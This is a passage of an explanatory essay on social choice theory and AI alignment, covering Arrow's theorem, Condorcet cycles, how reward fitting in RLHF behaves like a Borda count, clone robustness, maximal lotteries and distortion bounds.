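Knowing that people are selfish rules out many profiles, but this one remains possible. A delegate that allocates money, housing or computing time would regularly face such choices.

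Discussion can sometimes bring preferences closer to single-peaked, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites some empirical evidence for this. But a delegate that organised the discussion would influence the preferences it is supposed to serve.

### Dropping independence

A rule that violates independence can use more of each person's ranking. The best-known example is the Borda count, which gives an option points for its position on each list. Suppose 60 passengers on a bus rank the gym first, the restaurant second and home third, while the other 40 rank the restaurant first, home second and the gym third. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, the restaurant wins with 140 points, ahead of the gym with 120 and home with 40, even though 60 of the 100 passengers prefer the gym to the restaurant.

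One argument for this result is that the 40 put the gym two places below the restaurant, which may mean they feel more strongly than the 60 do. But if the driver removes home from the list, the gym beats the restaurant by 60 points to 40. The winner therefore depends on whether the list includes an option that nobody puts first. A delegate that writes its own list could exploit this by adding options that cannot win. The passengers can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences.

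Independence has drawbacks too. The political scientist Gerry Mackie points out that it treats even real contenders as irrelevant. In the American presidential election of 2000, it would forbid using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to compare Al Gore with George W. Bush, although Nader was on the ballot. The economist Marc Fleurbaey objects that it excludes information about fairness. Suppose two people have each received a basket of fruit. To find out whether either envies the other, we have to ask whether either would rather swap. The swap isn't one of the options being compared, so independence forbids using their answers.

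### Settling for less than a ranking

The collective ranking might not need to be fully transitive. It could keep transitivity for strict preferences but drop it for ties. The delegate could then put one option above another only when every passenger does, and treat all other pairs as tied. Amartya Sen showed in 1969 that this rule meets Arrow's other conditions.

It is also nearly useless in the car, where every pair is tied because the passengers disagree about all of them. Allan Gibbard proved that every rule meeting these conditions is what he called a liberum veto oligarchy. Under such a rule, the collective ranking follows a group of people, the oligarchs, whenever they all agree, and each oligarch can veto a ranking that reverses their own strict preference. A small oligarchy leaves most people with no say on the pairs the oligarchs agree about, while a large one produces deadlock,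 which under delegated control would leave the AI free to choose. A similar theorem covers collective rankings that are transitive but leave some pairs unranked.

A delegate that has to act once might need only a winner, not a ranking. That doesn't help much by itself, because a similar impossibility theorem holds for rules that choose a single option, as *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) notes. Rules that choose at random are less constrained. For example, a maximal lottery is a random choice that no other random choice beats in expected majority comparisons. With the three passengers' rankings, it gives each destination the same chance.

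Giving up unanimity achieves even less. The additional rules this allows either fix the order of some pair of options regardless of what anyone wants or systematically go against one person's preferences. Fixing a few pairs in advance may be sensible. For example, a car's designers might rank staying on the road above driving into a river, whatever the passengers prefer. But if the passengers are still free to rank at least three options, Arrow's theorem applies to those options.

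### Using the strength of preferences

People could also give the delegate utilities instead of rankings. Sen proved in 1970 that this does not avoid Arrow's impossibility if each person's utilities are on a separate, arbitrary scale.

In the first utility table, Ana gave the gym 10 and the restaurant 9. If we multiply her numbers by ten and subtract 90, they become 10 and 0. When her scale is arbitrary, both versions describe the same preferences, so the rule must treat them alike. We could tell a slight preference from a strong one by comparing this gap with the gap between the restaurant and home in Ana's numbers, but independence forbids using a third option to rank the gym and the restaurant. We could also compare it with the gap in Ben's numbers, but that requires a scale they share. Without either comparison, the only information left about two options is who prefers which, and Arrow's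 theorem applies as before.

If the numbers are comparable between people, the theorem no longer applies. The delegate can add up the utilities, as utilitarians recommend, or give priority to whoever is worst off, as John Rawls recommends. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) takes this approach to AI. It assumes that people's preferences follow a linear model and shows that maximising social welfare is then a linear optimisation problem, which computers solve routinely. Someone still has to decide how many of Ana's points are worth one of Chloe's, which is harder than the calculation.

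Designers sometimes settle this by scoring each person's worst option 0 and best option 1. This imposes a common scale, but it violates independence, because each person's score for the gym then depends on what else is on the list.

Grades are a less demanding alternative. Each passenger could grade each destination excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible, and the car could rank destinations by their median grade. With an odd number of people, this method meets all of Arrow's conditions, adapted to grades. Independence holds because a destination's median depends only on its own grades. In a 2012 interview, Arrow agreed that letting voters sort options into such classes "changes the nature of voting" and that his theorem did not cover it. But the method requires comparing people's standards instead of their utilities, so people have to mean roughly the same thing by "good". If their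 standards may differ in any way, grades carry no more usable information than rankings, and an impossibility theorem much like Arrow's returns.

### How often majorities cycle

Arrow's theorem says nothing about how often a rule runs into trouble. One way to estimate this for majority voting is to look for a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in head-to-head votes. If there isn't one, the cause is either a cycle or a tie. Todd and Volić checked four collections of ranked ballots:

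| Votes | Number | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| Australian elections | 328 | 100% |
| US elections | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 73.6% |

Cycles seem to be even rarer in national politics. Barbaro and Kurella used surveys from 59 countries to reconstruct voters' rankings of parties or candidates in 253 elections. One of these, the Peruvian presidential election of 2011, had no Condorcet winner because of a cycle, but the cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented voters. Five of the 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates in their data were cyclic.

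Their explanation is that voters' preferences largely follow ideology. Nearly every possible ranking turns up in a large survey, so preferences are never perfectly single-peaked. But voters seldom rank the middle party last, and that is usually enough to prevent a cycle.

The online polls are probably a better guide to a delegate's everyday decisions. Those with a Condorcet winner had on average only 33 voters and as many as nine options, which need not lie on anything like a left–right scale. Some of the polls without one had ties rather than cycles, since ties are common in small groups. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates ties from cycles in a collection that covers many kinds of rankings. In that collection, 86 per cent of elections have a Condorcet winner, and another 8 per cent have an option that ties at least once but never loses.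 For rankings of cities, the figures are only 37 and 28 per cent, which leaves about a third in which every option loses at least once.

Cycles are more common in mathematical models than in national elections. Three people can rank three options without ties in 216 ways, of which 12 (5.6 per cent) produce a cycle. For a large electorate, *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) gives a 1/16 probability of a cycle, assuming that every division of the voters among the possible rankings is equally likely. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) finds that when voters rank options at random, near ties in every head-to-head vote make a cycle much more likely and a Condorcet winner far less likely.

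### Cycles in the training of language models

Cycles matter for RLHF because a reward function gives every answer a single number, and numbers can't go round in a circle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, leaving ties aside, a reward function can agree with the majority on every pair of answers if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. They then prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows. For n answers to one prompt,

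P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

The result assumes that at least three people judge the answers and that each has a complete ranking without ties. They draw their rankings independently from the same probability distribution. In the simplest version, all rankings are equally likely. In the more general one, called the Luce model, each answer has a weight, and a person builds a ranking by repeatedly picking one of the remaining answers with a probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay between two fixed positive limits, so no answer can be overwhelmingly better than the rest, however many there are.

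In the Luce version, the constants also depend on the number of people. Suppose one answer has twice the weight of another, so that each person prefers it with a probability of two-thirds. A majority then prefers it about 74 per cent of the time with three people, and over 99.9 per cent of the time with 101. If we fix a set of answers with unequal weights and keep adding people, majorities eventually follow the weights and the cycles disappear. The theorem therefore applies to a few people judging many answers of broadly similar appeal.

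A thousand answers contain more than 166 million sets of three, so it is unsurprising that at least one set forms a cycle. A cycle among mediocre answers also does little harm if one answer beats all the others. But Liu and colleagues show that, under the same assumptions, the probability that such an answer exists also shrinks towards zero. With three people, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

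When a cycle does occur, the trained reward function doesn't show it. Suppose two-thirds of people prefer answer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each of these majorities requires a reward gap of log 2, or about 0.69. But the gaps from A to B, B to C and C back to A must add up to zero, so no reward function fits all three majorities. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives the three answers equal rewards, which wrongly predicts an even split on every pair.

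*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that a more detailed reward model can make this problem worse. A model that can tell more answers apart captures more of the real differences between them, but it also exposes more cycles that no single reward can fit. In experiments on data including joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

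### Does Arrow's theorem rule out universal alignment?

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra 2023) applies Arrow's theorem to the people whose comparisons train a language model. Mishra uses the theorem to conclude that there is no unique voting rule for aligning AI democratically through RLHF. Mishra also concludes that aligning AI with everyone is impossible, but this relies on a theorem of Sen's about individual rights, not on Arrow's.

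Even the first needs rewording. Arrow showed that every rule breaks at least one of his conditions, not that several rules are equally good or that nobody can have reasons for choosing one. Developers who disagree about which condition matters least can therefore train different models on the same people's preferences. In Mishra's own example, 30 per cent of people rank three answers in the order 1, 2, 3, while 45 per cent rank them 2, 3, 1 and 25 per cent rank them 3, 1, 2. Answer 2 has the most first places (Mishra mistakenly names answer 1), yet 55 per cent of people prefer answer 1 to it. The majorities form a cycle, so someone will have grounds to object to any choice. Mishra's proposal that developers should publish their voting rules is a reasonable response.

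A developer can reject several of Arrow's conditions without giving one person control:

- Unrestricted domain. Mishra's list leaves this condition out, but the theorem is false without it, as the choice of temperature shows. When people ask for working code or a correct date, their preferences among the answers are unlikely to take every possible form.
- Independence. Common training methods already violate it. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, shows that under ideal conditions direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model, favours answers with high Borda scores.
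- A collective ranking. A chatbot has to produce an answer, not rank all possible answers, and it can give different answers on different occasions.
- Rankings as the only input. Developers can ask for grades or ratings, if they are willing to assume that people use them in similar ways.

Developers can also avoid some of the conflict by giving different users different models. Mishra similarly recommends models for particular groups and tasks. If "universal alignment" means that everyone gets what they want from the same decision, we don't need Arrow's theorem to show that it is impossible. If Ana wants to go to the gym, Ben wants to go to the restaurant, and there is only one car, no decision gives both of them what they want.

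A delegate often can't use that last way out. Even if it can write each resident a different letter about a new road, it has to choose one route for all of them. It would then have to give up one of the other conditions, and its principals have reason to watch which one. If it drops independence, whoever draws up the list of routes can influence the result, so the principals would need to settle how routes get onto the list before anyone knows how the residents rank them.

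## How training on human feedback combines conflicting preferences

A developer who fits one reward function to many people's comparisons is using an aggregation rule, whether or not anyone chose it, because the fit turns those comparisons into a single ranking of answers. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that everyone's choices come from the same rewards plus random error, so it treats disagreement as noise. This does little harm when people judge whether a program runs, but when they want different things, the fit also determines whose wishes prevail.

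### Reward fitting as a Borda count

An answer's Borda score is its average share of wins against the other answers. Halpern and colleagues state a theorem that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers exactly by their Borda scores. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that comparisons cover all pairs evenly, and that training can set each answer's reward independently.

The proof is short. Let p(x, z) be the share of people who prefer answer x to answer z, and let σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) be the logistic curve. The fit chooses the rewards r that minimise

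L(r) = −Σ p(x, z) log σ(r(x) − r(z)),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different answers. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero. For answer x this gives

Σ [σ(r(x) − r(z)) − p(x, z)] = 0,

where the sum now covers every other answer z. So the wins that the fitted rewards predict for x add up to the wins that x really has. The predicted total depends only on r(x) and rises with it: it equals the sum of σ(r(x) − r(z)) over all answers, including x itself, minus a constant ½. The answer with the higher reward therefore has more predicted wins, which means more real wins and a higher Borda score.

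The equation is much older than language models. Ernst Zermelo had it in 1929, in a paper on scoring tournaments.

### Three people against two

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to accept a job offer. Answer A tells the user to accept, answer B recommends accepting but lists some reservations, and answer C lists considerations without recommending anything. Three people rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with the other answers, B wins 70 per cent and C wins 20 per cent, so B gets the highest reward even though three of the five people prefer A to B.

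If we set A's reward to 0, the best fit gives B about 0.31 and C about −1.24. The predictions are wrong for every pair, but each answer's average comes out right:

| Comparison | Share who prefer the first | Share the fitted rewards predict |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

Without C, A wins 60 per cent of the remaining comparisons, so it gets the higher reward. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, and nobody ranked C first. The fit therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, because its ranking of A and B depends on whether C is in the data. The same thing happened with the bus passengers, but there the driver had deliberately chosen to use a Borda count.

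In training, C's influence depends on how often it appears. Suppose developers draw the answers for comparison at random from a language model, and count a comparison between identical answers as a tie. B wins 40 percentage points more often than A does against C, and 10 points less often than A does against either A or B. B therefore comes out ahead of A whenever C makes up more than a fifth of the answers drawn. A change in how often the model produces each answer can thus change the result even if people's preferences stay the same.

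The last step of RLHF can turn a small lead into near-certainty. In the idealised version that Halpern and colleagues analyse, the trained model produces an answer with a probability proportional to

(its probability under the starting model) × e^(βr),

where β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. If the starting model gives A, B and C equally often, β = 1 raises B to 51 per cent of answers and leaves A with 38. With β = 10, B makes up more than 95 per cent.

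Some people would welcome B's victory because nobody ranks it last. The Borda count favours answers that are widely acceptable over answers that many people love and many others hate. Its critics reply that this rewards blandness.

Developers can also change the rule without meaning to. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects replace people's split judgements with the majority's choice before they fit the reward. The fitted reward then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first again. But the unanimous preference for B over C now counts for no more than the 60 per cent preference for A over B.

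### Near-duplicate answers

Language models often produce several versions of the same answer. Adding three paraphrases of A to the example makes C one answer in six, which is below the one-fifth threshold. A then overtakes B, assuming people split evenly between any two versions of A. Adding three paraphrases of C instead would increase B's lead.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) define a formal test for this weakness. A method is robust to approximate clones if, whenever someone adds an answer close enough to an existing one, the two get almost the same reward and the rewards of the existing answers barely change. They prove that the standard fit fails this test.

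Their repair gives each answer a weight. It requires a measure of distance between answers, usually based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. An answer's weight is the fraction of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Suppose that space is a square, with answers at three of its corners:

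| Answer's position | Weight | Weight after adding a near-copy at (0.9, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.34 |
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.42, shared with the near-copy |

Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two answers' weights. In the job example, if the four versions of A shared the weight that A had alone, B would return to first place. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit passes their test if people's rewards change only gradually with distance and the data accurately reflect people's preferences on every pair.

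They tried both methods on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of people, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. After they added near-duplicates to the data, the topic that the standard method rewarded most changed from romance to art. The weighted method's rewards hardly changed. They built this one example to show the problem, and they say it does not show how common the problem is in practice.

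The repair also depends on how distance is measured. If an embedding put "take the tablets" next to "do not take the tablets", these opposite pieces of advice would share a weight. The repair does not restore independence either. C is not a copy of A or B, so it keeps its weight and still determines which of them ranks higher.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

When each answer has its own reward, fitting the rewards to people's comparisons never reverses a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers x to y, x beats every other answer at least as often as y does and always beats y, so x has the higher Borda score. But developers also need rewards for answers that nobody has judged, so they use a reward model, which calculates rewards from features of the text. The rewards of different answers can then no longer be set independently.

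The simplest reward model is linear. Each answer has a fixed list of features, its reward is a weighted sum of them, and training chooses only the weights. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that fitting a linear reward can reverse a preference that everyone shares, even if the developer knows each person's complete ranking. Their theorem covers the Bradley–Terry method and a broad class of others that minimise a convex loss.

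*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with an example of one person and three answers. In a version with numbers filled in, the person scores an answer by adding half the value of its first feature to the full value of its second. The squares of the two fitted weights must add up to 1, which limits the size of the rewards.

| Answer | First feature | Second feature | Person's own score | Fitted reward |
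|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The person prefers c to b, but the best fit ranks b above c. Two of the three comparisons involve a, which differs from the others mainly in its first feature, so a large weight on that feature reduces the loss considerably. Answers b and c have such similar features that no permitted weights could reduce the loss on their comparison by much. The best fit therefore puts nearly all the weight on the first feature.

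The problem would disappear with only one person and no limit on the weights, because training could copy that person's own weights and scale them up. When people disagree, their disagreement limits the weights, because training penalizes a large gap between two rewards whenever some people prefer the answer with the lower one. Ge and colleagues' counterexample uses six answers in three close pairs, and two groups of people who rank the pairs in opposite orders. Both groups prefer the same answer in one of the pairs, but the fitted rewards reverse that preference. One value in the published proof is wrong, but Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that it can be corrected without affecting the theorem.

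The counterexample also shows that the method violates a second condition, majority consistency. This condition requires the method to choose a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair if some linear reward produces that ranking.

Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the first failure matters even though a large group of people will seldom agree unanimously, because developers also train models on written principles, and we can treat each principle as a voter. Three principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness will often agree. When they do, a reversal gives the higher reward to an answer that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful than another.

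### Richer models and better data

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both failures persist with a more flexible reward model, in which the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. For degree d, their counterexample needs d(d + 1) + 2 answers, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. A more flexible model can fit a given counterexample and still fail on a larger one. They also extend the unanimity result to small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters, and conjecture that it holds for deeper networks and for transformers, the type of network behind language models. All these results assume fixed features, but developers often train the features together with the reward.

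More detailed features don't get rid of cycles either. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's error into two parts, one from answers that the model can't tell apart and one from preferences that no single set of rewards can fit. Take the earlier cycle of two-thirds majorities, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A model that can't tell A and C apart has to give them equal rewards. Its best fit gives B the same reward too, and all its error is of the first kind. A model that can tell all three apart has only the second kind of error, but its best fit also gives them equal rewards, so it makes the same predictions.

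With unlimited data and a perfect fit, extra detail can't increase the total error, because a model can always ignore it. Dong and colleagues found the lowest total error at an intermediate level of detail, probably because of a limit on the data, the permitted rewards or the fitting.

Changing the data works better, at least in theory. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear fit respects every unanimous preference, even about answers outside the data, if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the distance between the two answers is the same in every comparison. The proof assumes that at least two people have preferences that point in different directions. Developers can equalise the distances by rescaling, but covering all directions evenly is harder and may require new comparisons.

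Majority consistency still fails under these conditions, though Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is always desirable. A compromise may be better, because if 51 per cent of people want one thing and 49 per cent want another, majority consistency gives the first group everything, and a shift of two percentage points would give everything to the second.

### Enforcing the conditions directly

Developers could instead drop the standard loss and design a method to meet the conditions. A method that uses only the majority's choice on each pair can be majority consistent, but Ge and colleagues prove that no such method can guarantee unanimity if the reward has to be linear.

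They propose a method that meets both conditions. It fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it takes the answers that some linear reward could put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one that wins the most majority contests. Developers would need to find out which preferences are unanimous and which answer each majority prefers, and could estimate both from samples. The method also assumes that some linear reward could produce each person's own ranking. Otherwise, there may be no linear reward that respects every unanimous preference, in which case the method returns nothing.

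Nasipuri and colleagues remove this assumption by adding a separate correction to each answer's linear reward. They look for the smallest total correction that respects every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible. When majority preferences form a cycle, they drop some to break it. A solution always exists. If there are m answers, and each preferred answer's reward must be at least η higher, the total correction never has to exceed about ηm²/4, and some cases require at least half of that.

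The corrections apply only to answers in the data. A new answer has none, so its reward comes from the linear part alone, which may still violate the conditions. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore developed a second version that also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. They tested it on rankings by groups of five people, who each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. In each trial they combined 500 such groups, and then counted how often the linear part alone reversed a preference:

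| Preferences reversed | Standard linear fit | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Majority but not unanimous | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| All | 17.51% | 1.39% |

The improvement is large, but they counted reversals on the same comparisons they used to choose the weights. Their method is also designed to reduce that count directly, unlike the standard fit. The test doesn't show how well either method would score new statements, which is what a reward model is for.

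### Keeping the cycles

Every method described so far produces a single ranking, so it must either break any cycle or treat the answers in it as equal. Another approach keeps the comparisons and picks an answer at random using a maximal lottery, which no other lottery beats on average.

In the cycle of two-thirds majorities, each majority has a margin of 1/3, because 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Let a, b and c be the chances that the lottery gives the three answers, and compare the lottery with each answer in turn:

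- Against A, the lottery gains c/3 from drawing C and loses b/3 from drawing B, so c must be at least b.
- Against B, it gains a/3 and loses c/3, so a must be at least c.
- Against C, it gains b/3 and loses a/3, so b must be at least a.

All three conditions hold only if a = b = c = 1/3.

In a three-way cycle, the lottery gives each answer a chance proportional to the majority margin between the other two. In Mishra's example, 55 per cent of people prefer answer 1 to answer 2, 75 per cent prefer 2 to 3, and 70 per cent prefer 3 to 1. The margins are 10 points between answers 1 and 2, 50 between 2 and 3, and 40 between 3 and 1, so the chances are 50 per cent for answer 1, 40 per cent for answer 2 and 10 per cent for answer 3. A reward model fitted to these preferences would rank answer 2 first, answer 3 second and answer 1 last, because their Borda scores are 0.6, 0.475 and 0.425.

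If one answer beats every other by a majority, the lottery always chooses it. In the job example it always chooses A, whether or not C is in the data.

Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to a whole language model. As Halpern and colleagues describe it, developers train a model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and do not reduce the predictions to a reward for each answer. They then treat training as a game between two language models, in which each tries to produce the answer that people prefer. The goal is a model π that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent π′:

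max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′).

For a single prompt with a finite list of answers, the solution is the maximal lottery. No one can list all the answers to an open-ended prompt, so developers approximate the solution through self-play, in which the model competes against versions of itself. They usually keep RLHF's penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The penalty changes the solution somewhat but makes it unique.

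This method loses less welfare than reward fitting in the worst case, but it gives up several other things:

- Consistent answers. When majorities form a cycle, two users who ask the same question may get opposite advice.
- Compromise. In the job example, the lottery always chooses A, although two of the five people rank it last and nobody ranks B last.
- Independence. If C drops out of the three-way cycle, A's chance rises from one-third to certainty and B's falls to zero, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.
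- Stability under near-duplicates. Exact copies do no harm, but a paraphrase of A that 50.1 per cent of people prefer to the original, and that does equally well against everything else, takes over A's whole chance. This matters little if the two versions really do mean the same thing.

A simpler random method picks one person at random and follows that person's ranking. In the job example, it chooses A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, whether or not C is an option. Nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* shows that, if people's preferences are linear in fixed features, a single model can reproduce the method's average effect on everyone's welfare. The method's weakness is that it can never choose an answer that everyone ranks second.

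Developers can also preserve the disagreement by training several reward functions. Three equally weighted functions can represent a cycle of two-thirds majorities, which a single function can't, if each ranks the answers in the cycle's order from a different starting point. A chatbot could then show the user several answers, pick the one that suits them, or vary its answers between conversations.

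These options suit a system that answers the same question many times, because each group can get its preferred answer some of the time. A delegate choosing the route for a road makes only one random draw. If most residents prefer route A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, then most will prefer another route to the one it picks.

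## What comparisons reveal about welfare, and how much is lost

A delegate meant to do the most good overall has to find the option with the highest average utility, so it needs to know how strongly people feel. A comparison records only which of two options a person chose. Comparisons still give some information about how strongly people feel, because those who feel strongly make fewer mistakes when choosing. But even an unlimited number of comparisons may not show which option is better on average.

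### Why more comparisons do not help

Suppose a developer asks a huge number of people to choose between two answers, y and z, once each, and 60 per cent choose y. Assume that someone who values y more than z by d points chooses y with probability σ(d), the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model. At least two very different populations fit this result:

| Population | Who | How much more they value y | Chance that they choose y |
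|---|---|---|---|
| First | Everyone | 0.405 | 60% |
| Second | 80% of people | 1.1 | 75% |
| Second | 20% of people | −10 | Almost 0 |

In the second population, y wins 0.8 × 75 = 60 per cent of comparisons, just as in the first. But the average utility gap is 0.8 × 1.1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.12, so z has the higher average. Asking another million people would only make the estimate of 60 per cent more precise.

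The chance that a person chooses the better answer does not rise linearly with the gap in utility between the two answers, so a developer can't work out the average gap from the vote share. A gap of 5 points gives a 99.3 per cent chance of choosing the better answer and a gap of 10 gives 99.995 per cent, so the extra 5 points barely change the vote share. If the chance were instead ½ + cd, where d is the gap and c is a constant, the vote share would be ½ + c times the average gap, and the developer could calculate the average gap from it. Halpern and colleagues state the general result that, unless the curve is linear, populations with identical vote shares can differ in average utility, even when there are only two answers.

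A straight line can't hold for every gap, because it would eventually give probabilities above 1. The required property does hold in a special model where each person's utilities add up to 1 and the person votes for each option with a probability equal to its utility. The number of votes for an option then estimates its total utility. But someone who values the gym at 0.8 and home at 0.2 would have to vote for home one time in five.

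Pooling different people's answers loses the information. With enough comparisons from Ana alone, the developer could work out the gaps between her utilities, setting aside the ambiguities that arise even for one person. To compare her gaps with Ben's, the developer would still have to assume that both choose equally carefully. If Ben has the same utilities but answers more carelessly, the model will estimate smaller gaps for him, as if he cared less, and a delegate that relies on it will give him less weight.

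### Measuring the loss

Since a delegate can't always find the best option, it makes sense to ask how far from the best it might end up. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proposed a measure in 2006, which they called distortion. It is the worst-case value of

(welfare of the best option) / (welfare of the option the rule chooses),

where welfare is the sum of everyone's utilities, and the worst case covers all the utilities that fit what the rule has seen. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost. A distortion of 4 means that people may get only a quarter of the achievable benefit.

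With rankings alone, the worst-case loss of welfare has no limit, because multiplying one person's utilities by a million doesn't change their ranking. Researchers therefore usually assume that each person's utilities are at least 0 and add up to 1. This gives everyone equal weight, which is a moral choice as well as a technical one.

The three passengers' cyclic rankings show how the measure works: Ana's order is gym, restaurant, home, Ben's is restaurant, home, gym, and Chloe's is home, gym, restaurant. Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, prove that the worst case always occurs when each person divides their point equally among their top few options and gives the rest nothing. That leaves 3 possibilities for each passenger and 27 in all. If the car goes to the gym, this is the worst of them:

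| | Gym | Restaurant | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Ben | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chloe | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1/3 | 5/6 | 11/6 |

Home is worth 5.5 times as much as the gym. The three destinations are alike in the profile, so the other two are just as risky.

Choosing at random is much safer. If each destination has a one-third chance, each passenger expects 1/3 of a point whatever their utilities are, for a total of 1. No destination can be worth more than 11/6, since the passenger who ranks it first can give it at most 1, the one who ranks it second at most 1/2, and the one who ranks it last at most 1/3. The distortion is therefore 11/6, or about 1.83, and no other lottery does better on these rankings.

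Ebadian and colleagues also give a linear program that finds the best lottery for any set of rankings and calculates its distortion. A delegate could use it to calculate the guarantee for its own principals, which may be far better than the general worst case. For example, if everyone ranks the same option first, that option is certain to be the best.

### What rankings guarantee when there are many options

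When n people rank m options, plurality voting, which picks the option with the most first places, has a distortion of at most m². The winner has at least n/m first places, and a person's first choice is worth at least 1/m to them, so the winner's total is at least n/m². No option can be worth more than n in total, so the best option is worth at most m² times as much as the winner.

No rule that always picks a definite winner can do much better. In one example, 90 people in nine equal groups rank 10 options. Each group ranks a different option first, and everyone ranks option x second.

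- If the rule picks x, people may care only about their first choices, and x is then worth nothing.
- If the rule picks one group's favourite, its 10 supporters may be indifferent between all the options, while everyone else divides their point between their own favourite and x. The winner is then worth 10 × 0.1 = 1, and x is worth 80 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.1 = 41.

The ratio in this example grows roughly as m²/2, so plurality is optimal among such rules up to a constant factor, as *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) notes.

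Lotteries reduce the order of the loss from m² to √m. To see why they can't reduce it further, take 100 options and 1,000 people in ten equal groups with different favourites. Any lottery gives at least one of the ten favourites a chance of 10 per cent or less. Suppose that favourite's 100 supporters value nothing else and the other 900 people are indifferent among all the options. The favourite is then worth 100 + 900 × 0.01 = 109, and every other option is worth 9. The lottery's expected value is at most 0.1 × 109 + 0.9 × 9 = 19, so the favourite is worth at least 5.7 times as much. With more options, the ratio approaches half of √m. A rule published in 2024 achieves the √m order, which settled the question apart from the constant.

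These results are an awkward guide to choosing a voting rule. Plurality counts only first choices, yet it has the best distortion guarantee of any rule without randomness, while the Borda count and the Copeland rule have unbounded distortion in the same model. Either the usual objections to plurality are mistaken or the model leaves something out.

### When costs are distances

One response is to assume more about people's preferences. In the metric version of the problem, people and options are points in some space, and the distance between a person and an option measures how bad that option is for them. The goal is to choose an option with a small average distance from people, using only their rankings. This suits decisions such as where to build a clinic, and political scientists have long used similar models for elections.

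*Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) explains the basic limit with two people. Suppose two possible sites, a and b, are 4 kilometres apart. Ana prefers a and Ben prefers b. Ana may live at a and Ben halfway between the sites, making the average distance 1 kilometre to a and 3 to b. Or Ben may live at b and Ana halfway, which reverses the numbers. The rankings are the same in both cases, so whichever site the rule picks may be three times as far away on average as the better one. Tossing a coin gives an average of 2 kilometres, which is twice the average distance to the better site.

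A factor of 3 is also enough when one option beats all the others in majority votes. Let A be that option, let B be the best option, and let D be the distance between them. At least half of the people are no further from A than from B, and each of them is at least D/2 from B, because otherwise the route from A to B through their home would be shorter than D. The average distance to B is therefore at least D/4. Choosing A instead of B adds no distance for those people and at most D for each of the others, so it raises the average by at most D/2. This increase is at most twice B's average, so A's average is at most three times B's.

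Condorcet cycles make the general case much harder. Researchers conjectured in 2015 that a deterministic rule could always achieve a factor of 3, but they could prove only 5. Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah proved the conjecture in 2020. Plurality Veto, a later and simpler rule, also achieves 3. Each option starts with one token for each voter who ranks it first. Voters then take turns removing a token from the option they like least among those that still have tokens, and the option with the last token wins.

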